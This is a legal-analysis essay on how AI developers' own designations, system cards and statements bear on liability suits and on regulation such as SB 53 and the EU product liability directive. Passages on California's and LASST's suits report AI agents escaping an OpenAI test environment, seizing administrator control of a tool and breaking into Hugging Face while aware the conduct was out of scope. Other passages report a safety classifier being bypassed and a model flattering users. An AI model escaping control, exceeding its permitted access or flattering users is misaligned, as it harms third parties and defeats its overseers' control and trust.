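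A warning to users does little for people whom a user deliberately attacks. Someone planning a biological attack does not want to avoid the harm, and he can learn which model to try from a notice that it may help novices make weapons. OpenAI has made a related argument in a suit over the Florida State shooting. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

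Third parties can still bring product claims. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the Supreme Court of California let people in another car claim under strict liability for injuries from a collision that a defect had allegedly caused. The court thought that bystanders deserved, if anything, more protection than buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product. A bystander's best claim against an AI developer will usually concern the system's design.

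Two comments in the *Restatement (Third)* deal with the limits of warnings. Under one, a seller may have to warn people other than its customers if they are in a position to reduce the risk. Companies that make synthetic DNA to order, for instance, might screen orders more carefully if they knew that novices could now get expert help, and a public designation arguably warns them. Under the other, a warning does not excuse a seller that could reasonably have designed the danger out, so Firm B could not have protected itself by publishing a designation and leaving its model unfiltered.

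### Not testing is a weak defence

A developer that never tested its model for dangerous biological capabilities has no designation for victims to quote. Its ignorance may not protect it, though, because American courts hold manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. The leading case is *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products* (1973), in which a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for an insulation worker who had developed fatal diseases from asbestos. The court said that a manufacturer must keep up with scientific discoveries and test its products in proportion to the danger. The evidence indicated that none of the asbestos makers had ever tested how their products affected insulation workers.

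By that reasoning, a court would treat an AI developer as knowing what published research and its rivals' system cards had revealed, and what reasonable tests would have found. California's rule on warnings is somewhat narrower. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), the state's Supreme Court limited strict liability for missing warnings to risks known, or knowable from the generally recognised and prevailing best scientific knowledge. A secret test at one company would not count as generally recognised knowledge, but designations published by several leading developers might.

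The victims still have to prove what the missing test would have found, and tests of AI models often give mixed results, as ChatGPT agent's did. Firm B could argue that similar results would have been inconclusive. The victims have a good reply, because mixed results were enough for OpenAI to add safeguards.

### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will soon give victims in Europe a stronger claim than the 1985 product liability law it replaces. It covers products that reach the EU market or enter service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, both from 2025, therefore stay under the old law, and no court can have applied the new one yet.

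The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly makes software a product. Its preamble names AI systems, includes software used over the internet and treats AI providers as manufacturers. But it also excludes information, so the argument about design and ideas will probably return. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held under the old law that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed harmful advice about treating pain with grated horseradish. Firm B would compare its model's answers to that column, and the victims would reply that the model, unlike a newspaper, helps a user troubleshoot his experiment.

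A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court has to consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product and any relevant safety interventions it made. A promise that users "cannot cause severe harm" may therefore raise the level of safety that people are entitled to expect. Unlike an American judge applying Rule 407, a European judge could also take account of filters that Firm B added after the attack. However, a better product or update does not by itself make the earlier version defective.

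An attacker's crime does not reduce the liability of a developer whose defective product also caused the damage. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, mainly injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. A company that loses money in an AI-assisted cyberattack would need another legal basis for a claim.

### Getting the test records

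Suppose Firm A launches its model in May 2027 and the September attack injures people in Germany. Under Article 9, the injured people must first present enough evidence to make their claim plausible. The court must then order Firm A to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. A designation is very useful at the first step because it shows that the company itself took the danger seriously.

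A designation would be less useful for obtaining records from a competitor that is not being sued, because Article 9 obliges only the defendant to disclose evidence. Victims suing Firm B could quote Firm A's announcement of a designation, but they could not use the article to get the test results that supported it.

Access to a developer's documents will also vary by country. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, updated August 2026), report that Denmark's draft law lets courts order a defendant to compile existing information into new documents, while Finland's does not require new material. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that many EU countries do not protect communications with in-house lawyers. A developer whose in-house lawyers edited a designation might have to hand over their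 drafts there.

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Article 10 creates several rebuttable presumptions, and a designation would help with some of them:

| What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes | Use of a designation |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence it had to disclose | Defect | Helps to obtain the disclosure order |
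| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | None by itself, since a company's framework is not law |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | Defect | Little, since a model that does what an attacker asks may not be malfunctioning |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | Useful if the developer named that kind of harm |
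| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Partial, since "cannot rule out" does not mean "likely" |

The fourth of these presumptions could help victims most, because causation is usually the hardest thing to prove. But it applies only if they establish the defect first.

### The defence that nobody could have known

Article 11 lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development-risk or state-of-the-art defence. The test is objective, so Firm B cannot succeed merely by showing that its own staff did not know about the defect.

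In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the Court of Justice interpreted the same defence in the old law. It held that producers are judged against the most advanced knowledge, whatever the industry's usual practice, but only if that knowledge was accessible. The Advocate General, who advises the court, gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer could not be expected to find. Any developer can find a system card that a competitor posts on its website in English. If Firm A's announcement describes the danger and the tests that exposed it, Firm B will struggle to prove that nobody could have discovered a similar danger in a similar model. An unpublished result in Firm A's files would weaken Firm B's defence much less.

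Releasing its model before Firm A's announcement may not protect Firm B. The directive also takes account of what was known while the product remained within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. If Firm B released its model in March and was still hosting it in September, Firm A's May announcement would count. This is less clear if Firm B had published the weights, because it could release a better version but could not make anyone install it.

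Firm A's dispute would be about its hedge. It could argue that the defence exists for cases like this, where a developer ran the best available tests and still could not tell whether the model was dangerous. The victims might cite *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), in which the English High Court rejected the defence under the old law. Blood services knew that some donated blood carried hepatitis C but had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge held that the defence did not cover a known risk, even if nobody could detect it in a particular bag.

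The analogy is good but imperfect, because the blood services knew that some of their products were infected, while Firm A knew only that its model might be dangerous. I think the victims have the better argument where the alleged defect is a missing safeguard, because Firm A could see that the model had no filter without knowing for certain what the model could do. If the alleged defect is a weakness in the filter that no researcher had yet discovered, the designation does not defeat the defence.

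### Which countries will apply the rules?

How much a designation helps victims against this defence depends partly on where they sue, because countries may depart from the defence under certain conditions. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that have chosen to keep it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft law would continue to disallow the defence, so victims suing there would not need a designation to overcome it.

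All 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and some will be late. By August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). A directive does not directly create obligations between private parties, so victims in a late country would have to ask judges to interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

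The directive may also fail to cover harm that a model causes during testing, before it reaches the market or enters service. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have dealt with other claims for harm caused by AI, but the European Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how the debate about liability for testing revived after a series of incidents involving AI agents. Lawmakers are divided over whether to bring back the withdrawn rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). For now, a designation of an unreleased model, like OpenAI's August statement about Astra, would probably be more useful in a European claim based on fault than in one based on a defective product.

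## How have plaintiffs used developers' own statements so far?

Since August 2025, bereaved families, American states and nonprofits have sued AI developers and cited the companies' own statements against them. They rely much more on incident reports, public safety assurances and executives' warnings than on capability designations.

Most of these statements appear in complaints, the documents that open lawsuits, which contain only allegations. The rules of evidence do not yet apply at that stage, so lawyers can quote whatever they think will help, though a court may later exclude a quoted statement or give it little weight. If the defendant asks for an early dismissal, the judge generally assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong.

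### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights shared by the whole community. It also accuses OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of OpenAI's gains and a fine of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

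The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested "models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's knowledge is important to the nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), the California Court of Appeal held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing of the hazard.

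California relies largely on OpenAI's own statements to prove this knowledge. It points out that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, though general warnings prove little about one set of tests. Its more specific evidence is that OpenAI recently told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

A court would probably admit that statement as the company's own. But to prove that the July attack was foreseeable, California has to show how many of the 80 incidents OpenAI knew about by then. The state writes that OpenAI and others identified several similar attacks only after July. The dates matter less for an injunction, because the judge would ask whether the danger is continuing.

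California also cites OpenAI's statement that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI may have meant this as an excuse, since it suggests that nobody at the company intended the attack, but the state uses it as evidence of "alarming gaps" in monitoring. The rule on opposing-party statements allows the state to use it this way.

### What did OpenAI know before the attack?

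Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, had already sued OpenAI over the same attack, in the same court, on 29 September. LASST alleged that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", meaning that they at least deliberately avoided learning the truth (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

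Much of LASST's account comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, and from a separate report that METR published the same day. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises the alleged sequence:

- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in a software tool that they were allowed to use.
- On 26 June, they took administrator control of the tool.
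- On 5 July, OpenAI took the tool offline. It resumed the tests two days later.
- On 10 and 11 July, agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's systems.

A designation could not have supplied these dates. But a report written in August describes what the company had worked out by then, and OpenAI may not have known in May that its agents were online. The best evidence of what it knew at the time is therefore that it took a tool offline on 5 July, which shows it had noticed something wrong. LASST will want the messages that staff exchanged before they restarted the tests. If those messages mention a security flaw but no escape, OpenAI can argue that it had notice of a different problem.

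OpenAI could argue that the report should be excluded because it was part of the company's response to the attack. That argument would probably fail for the findings, as it did for most of the fire department's report in *Rigsbee*, although that decision does not bind California courts.

METR's report is harder to use because OpenAI did not write it. LASST quotes METR's finding that some agents' reasoning showed they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". METR's description is hearsay if LASST offers it to prove what the agents wrote, unless OpenAI adopted it. The agents' original text is probably not hearsay, because the hearsay rule covers only statements by people.

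Even so, it is doubtful that an agent's awareness counts as the company's knowledge. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. But the section does not attribute an AI system's knowledge to its developer, and LASST's hacking claim still requires proof that OpenAI acted knowingly.

The court may first have to decide whether LASST can sue. A private party suing under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. LASST says it did, because its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing people about the attack. The Supreme Court of California accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023. LASST wants an injunction and no damages. OpenAI's spokesperson called the incident serious but the suit "completely without merit".

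### Safeguards switched off for testing

Both plaintiffs cite the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. LASST alleges that OpenAI ran its tests without the classifiers that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk hacking. California alleges that the company deliberately leaves out or removes such protections when it experiments. When a developer uses a filter in one place but not in another, that is good evidence that the filter was feasible.

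OpenAI has a strong reply. Developers remove safeguards in tests on purpose, and one that left every filter on would produce less reliable designations.

The plaintiffs can accept all of this and still argue that dangerous tests need a sealed environment. They can also point out that monitoring, unlike filters, need not interfere with a test. Staff or a separate program could have watched the agents and raised an alarm without changing the results. California's objection to the missing oversight is therefore more persuasive than its objection to the missing safeguards.

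### Broken promises as deception

California alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, though the opening paragraphs of the complaint do not identify them. In a negligence case, *Wal-Mart* and similar decisions would limit the value of this evidence, because a company's rules do not set the standard of care. California's deception claim avoids that problem because the state has to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, whether or not reasonable care required what OpenAI promised.

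An internal rule that nobody outside the company saw cannot have misled the public. California therefore also relies on what it says were OpenAI's public assurances about robust monitoring, secure test environments and constant oversight. OpenAI could answer that words such as "robust" are too vague to be false, but a promise of "constant" oversight, if the company made one, would be easier to disprove.

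The penalties also give the state a reason to rely on public statements. At $2,500 per violation, 80 losses of control would cost OpenAI only $200,000. However, California courts decide case by case what counts as one violation, and have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement. If a court counted one million users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. A judge could impose much less, but the penalty for a false assurance to the public may still be far larger than the penalty for the incident that exposed it.

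OpenAI's spokesman said that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned model activity, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He added that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This argument resembles Firm A pointing to laxer rivals, and under *The T.J. Hooper* a court could find the whole industry careless. The statement could also help the state, because OpenAI will find it hard to call the problem unforeseeable after saying that every major lab had identified it.

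California describes OpenAI as much less transparent. The state subpoenaed the company and says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. That may be one reason the opening of the complaint relies so heavily on public statements. If the case goes ahead, California can use pre-trial disclosure to seek the internal policies and messages.

The suit is at its first stage. *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*, a Reuters report of 23 November carried by The Jerusalem Post, mentions no action by the court. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after being served to respond, so OpenAI's response was not yet due in early December.

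### Executives' warnings

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits filed a broader suit in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The plaintiffs are the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. LASST's founder is among their lawyers. The nonprofits too rely on the Unfair Competition Law, and want an injunction.

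Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with hacking incidents and then quotes the defendants' leaders at length. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance of things going very badly at about 25%. Elon Musk compared AI development to "summoning the demon". The nonprofit plaintiffs also quote a Google DeepMind paper on severe harms and a share-offering document that Anthropic had filed two days earlier.

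The nonprofits use these warnings to prove that the companies know the danger and also that the danger is real. They write that the defendants "are not wrong". The second use is much harder, since each statement has to count as the words of the company it is offered against:

- Altman published one of the quoted warnings in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, so he cannot have been speaking for the company.
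- Musk made his remark in 2014, when SpaceX was building rockets and not AI models.
- Amodei gave his estimate in 2025 as head of an AI company, on a subject he could plainly speak about for Anthropic.
- Anthropic's filing is certainly the company's own statement.

A warning admissible against one defendant does not prove anything against the other four. The quotation from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg is among the mildest, since he acknowledged only "many important concerns" about misuse and human control. The specific incidents on the first page of the complaint involved OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so the case against Google, Meta and SpaceX in the opening paragraphs rests mainly on general warnings.

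These warnings are also much less specific than a designation, because a 25% chance of disaster is not a claim about any existing product. Predictions may carry more weight here than in a damages case, because an injunction is meant to prevent future harm. But the judge would still have to connect the predictions to something each company is doing now.

Alarming quotations may have less effect in these cases than they would before a jury. The Supreme Court of California held in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury in cases under the Unfair Competition Law, even when the state seeks penalties, so a judge would probably decide how much weight to give an old remark.

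### Florida and the call for regulation

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the ten claims include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state focuses on harm to children and on violence, including the shooting at Florida State University.

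Florida's complaint against OpenAI opens with a screenshot of the company's page about parental controls, as Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) reports. The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) disputes the page with the words "Not so." OpenAI had introduced these controls in September 2025, a month after the first suit over a teenager's death. The rule on subsequent remedial measures would probably not exclude the page, because Florida offers it as a false assurance and not as proof that the earlier product was unsafe. A company that adds a safeguard after one lawsuit can therefore face another over how it described that safeguard.

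Florida also alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the state's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. If Florida obtains those warnings, it may find them easier to use than California would. Its rule on employees' statements resembles the federal one, so the state would not have to prove that the employees who wrote them had authority to speak for the company.

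On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the state's lawyers called the injunction a rare request that the defendants "have publicly endorsed", and wrote that the company had asked the government to "tie them to the mast". Florida's attorney general said that Altman could join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down.

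This is a weak use of a developer's words. A company can, without contradicting itself, want a rule that slows every developer and oppose an order that stops only itself. Anthropic similarly separates its own plans from what it recommends for the industry. A public call for regulation is also not a judicial admission, which has to be a clear concession in the lawsuit. The call is better evidence that OpenAI recognised the danger and that a slower pace was at least conceivable.

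OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court. Florida called its arguments "frivolous" in a July motion to send the case back, as Mealey's reported in *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). The state filed its September motion in state court, which suggests the case had returned there. No ruling on the injunction appears to have followed.

### The families' suits

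*Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco in August 2025, concerns the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam. The parents rely partly on OpenAI's moderation data, alleging that its systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. If that is true, the flags gave OpenAI notice about a particular user, which is far more specific than a designation of what a model could do for some unknown person.

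The other record is the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In an amended complaint in October 2025, the parents alleged that the company had twice weakened the rules on self-harm before Adam died. The evidence rule on subsequent remedial measures does not cover changes made before an injury, so a jury could compare the versions. The parents argue that the changes show OpenAI acted deliberately, which would also support punitive damages.

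In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility, citing its own terms of use, which forbid users to get around safeguards, and saying that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The rule on opposing-party statements lets plaintiffs offer a developer's statements as proof that they are true, but it does not let the developer do the same. A developer that wants to prove its safeguards worked therefore usually needs a witness or reliable business records, not just its system card.

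Seven more suits followed that November, four of them over deaths. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings that it was dangerously prone to flattering users and agreeing with them. British Columbia has since sued over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. That claim also depends on what OpenAI's systems recorded about one user.

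### Why designations are mostly absent

Neither California nor the nonprofits cite a capability designation in the opening paragraphs of their complaints. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, does not mention one in his account of California's suit either. The opening paragraphs rely on other material:

| Kind of statement | California against OpenAI | Nonprofits against five developers |
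|---|---|---|
| Capability designations | None | None |
| Safety policies and assurances | Assurances about monitoring and secure testing, to prove deception; internal policies, to prove that OpenAI disregarded safety | None |
| Incident reports | The 80 losses of control and OpenAI's late discovery of the attack, to prove foreseeability and poor monitoring | Mostly press reports, to prove that harm has begun |
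| Remarks by executives and staff | A warning by current and former employees, to prove that the danger is urgent | Warnings by four chief executives, to prove knowledge and the scale of the danger |
| Other company documents | Blog posts and redacted messages, to prove that OpenAI obstructed the inquiry | Anthropic's filing and Google DeepMind's paper, for the same purpose as the executives' warnings |

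The employees' warning could be hard for California to use as proof that the danger is real. Former employees do not speak for OpenAI, and the state's courts would require evidence that current employees had authority to speak on the subject.

The suits over children and suicide could hardly cite a designation, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not track those harms. Timing is part of the explanation in the Hugging Face cases. OpenAI's precautionary statement and its later finding about Astra both came after the attack, so neither can prove what OpenAI knew in July. A designation for cyber capability from before the attack would be much better evidence of notice. But it would not prove that OpenAI knew its agents could escape, because a model can be skilled at hacking and still stay within its instructions.

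The Astra finding could still help California get an injunction. The state alleges that OpenAI's models can find new vulnerabilities and carry out attacks autonomously, which is close to OpenAI's definition of the Critical threshold. OpenAI could hardly dispute that description of Astra, so it would have to argue that the stricter security rules it announced in August make an injunction unnecessary.

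## When can a regulator hold a developer to its designation?

A regulator can often act before anyone gets hurt, so it avoids the causation problem that makes designations weak evidence in a tort suit. But it has to point to a legal rule that the developer broke or that applies to its model. A designation can help it do so in three ways:

- A statute may require the developer to publish its thresholds and test results, and penalise it for departing from its own framework.
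- A general ban on deception may cover anything the developer chose to tell the public.
- The designation may be evidence that a model is dangerous enough for some other rule, such as an export control, to apply.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the main duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must:

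- publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds and what safeguards it applies;
- follow that framework;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model, for which a system card is enough;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it complies with its framework.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

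The Act does not require a developer to designate any model, and it does not set the thresholds. If Firm B is large enough, it can no longer release a model without publishing a framework and its test results, but it could set its threshold so high that the results fall below it. The Act punishes a developer for breaking its current framework, but the developer can weaken that framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

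The ban on misleading statements has an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An honest but careless statement is therefore not protected. The exception would usually cover "we cannot rule out", because the phrase stays true even if the model later proves harmless. Repeating it becomes risky once a firm has learned more. If Firm A used the phrase again in August, the Attorney General could ask whether that was reasonable after the tester's June message.

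Each penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher argues that a $1 million penalty does little to deter a company worth $730 billion, as OpenAI then was. The penalty section covers only large developers, so smaller frontier developers face no penalty under the Act for making misleading statements, although the ban on such statements applies to them too.

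The Act gives the state two ways to find out about a breach. Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. A company that redacts a published document must explain why and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator knows what to ask for.

### Can private claimants use SB 53?

SB 53 does not address whether a claimant can use a framework or a system card as evidence in a private suit. It provides that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies. A claimant can therefore still offer a system card as an opposing-party statement. The hearsay rule applies in the same way whether or not the law required the company to publish the card.

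Developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The Act exempts these summaries from public-records requests but not from disclosure in a lawsuit, so a court might order a developer to hand over its own copy.

It is less clear whether breaking the Act can support a private claim. The Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets plaintiffs sue over breaches of other statutes. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed such a suit over a federal banking disclosure law even though Congress had removed the private right to sue under that law. By the same reasoning, a customer who lost money might sue over a developer's breach of its framework. The developer would reply that the California legislature deliberately left enforcement to the Attorney General. If the claim succeeded, the customer could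 win an injunction or restitution, but not damages.

An injured person might instead rely on section 669 of the California Evidence Code. Under that section, courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it injured someone by breaking a statute meant to protect that person from that kind of injury. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done.

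The victims would argue that SB 53 exists to prevent catastrophes and that Firm A broke it by departing from its framework. Firm A's best answer is that the Act is mainly about transparency and lets each company write its own rules. If a breach created a presumption of negligence, the firm with the most demanding framework would be held to the strictest legal standard. The Indiana Supreme Court wanted to avoid this result in *Wal-Mart*. But Wal-Mart's manual had no statutory backing, and a California court could reasonably treat that as an important difference.

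Congress could also make these questions moot by pre-empting SB 53. Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House recommended pre-empting state AI laws. Anthropic has proposed that Congress pre-empt them only if it passes a rigorous federal regime, and that even then people should keep their state statutory and common-law claims.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and the amended version closely follows California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

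The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act. They write a safety and security framework, send it to the Commission's AI Office, and report to the office on each model. METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on the Code, with steps for identifying and analysing risks and deciding which are acceptable.

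The AI Act requires a company to reduce risk adequately, so breaking its own framework is not automatically a breach, though it would be strong evidence of one. If a company designates a model as high-risk and leaves out the safeguards its framework prescribes, the Commission can ask why the company once thought them necessary.

The AI Act gives injured people no claim for damages, but its preamble leaves compensation under other EU law intact. The Act could also help them claim under the product liability directive, which presumes a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety rule. A company's own framework is not such a rule, but the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk might be.

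| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026, for general-purpose models |
| Enforcer | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Private claim under the law itself | None for penalties | None | None for damages |
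| Use of the documents in other private suits | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |

The European fines are much larger. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it misleading information, so a developer risks a fine if it describes a model's abilities one way in a system card and another way to the AI Office.

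No one has yet tested these powers on a designation. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. They may argue that the AI Act does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market. If they are right, a designation may also carry little weight under the Act until the company releases the model.

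### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The best-documented accusation that a developer failed to act on its own designation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI tests for three skills it found in past cyberattacks that did severe harm: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to attack at scale. GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model to pass the threshold on all three.

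OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability. It wrote that it had no definitive evidence of High capability but could not rule it out, so the designation was precautionary. Altman was less careful, saying that the model was the first to hit the High category (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Altman can speak for OpenAI on this subject, so a claimant could quote him alongside the system card.

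OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists three main requirements for a model with High cyber capability. The company must secure the model against theft, have safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it, and have safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) before using it internally on a large scale.

OpenAI did add protections against misuse, and Fortune (2026) reported that it held back full access through its programming interface. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to find a general way around one of these protections, a program that checks conversations. But OpenAI can argue that its safeguards were good enough, because the framework requires only that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Proving that a company left out a required safeguard is easier than proving that a safeguard was too weak, and the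 Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving one out.

The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment, and had therefore violated SB 53. OpenAI's system card supports part of the allegation. The company was monitoring its internal use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report its framework describes.

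OpenAI replied that its framework did not require these safeguards. In the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

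The framework's text favours the Midas Project's reading. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the table column that explains the risk. The next column lists the required safeguards and does not mention autonomy. Nolan quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who also thought the text was unambiguous.

OpenAI's reading does have some support. The column on risk gives the reason for the safeguard, and it is natural to read a rule in the light of its reason. Another table in the framework lists a misalignment safeguards report as a possible response to long-range autonomy when a model is High in any category. If every model with High cyber capability already needed such safeguards, this second rule would be partly redundant, though it would still cover models that are High only in biology.

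Even on its own reading of the rule, OpenAI applied it inconsistently. It designated the model High because it could not rule out the capability, but left out the safeguards because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. It also admitted that it had no robust tests for such autonomy and relied on substitutes. If "cannot rule out" had been the standard for both, OpenAI might have had to add the safeguards. It could answer that its framework treats autonomy only as a research category, without a formal threshold.

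If the Attorney General sued, a court would have to decide how to read an ambiguous framework. Contract law often interprets an unclear term against the party that wrote it, but courts are reluctant to penalise a company for breaking an unclear rule. The state would also have to prove, among other things, that OpenAI's internal use of the model was large-scale and that the *Preparedness Framework* was the document SB 53 required OpenAI to follow at the time.

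The claim that OpenAI misled the public looks weaker. In the system card's introduction, OpenAI states that it was "activating the associated safeguards", which suggests all of them, but it discloses the gap many pages later. A company trying to hide the gap would hardly have done that. The disclosure supports a defence of good faith, although it also gave the Midas Project its best evidence.

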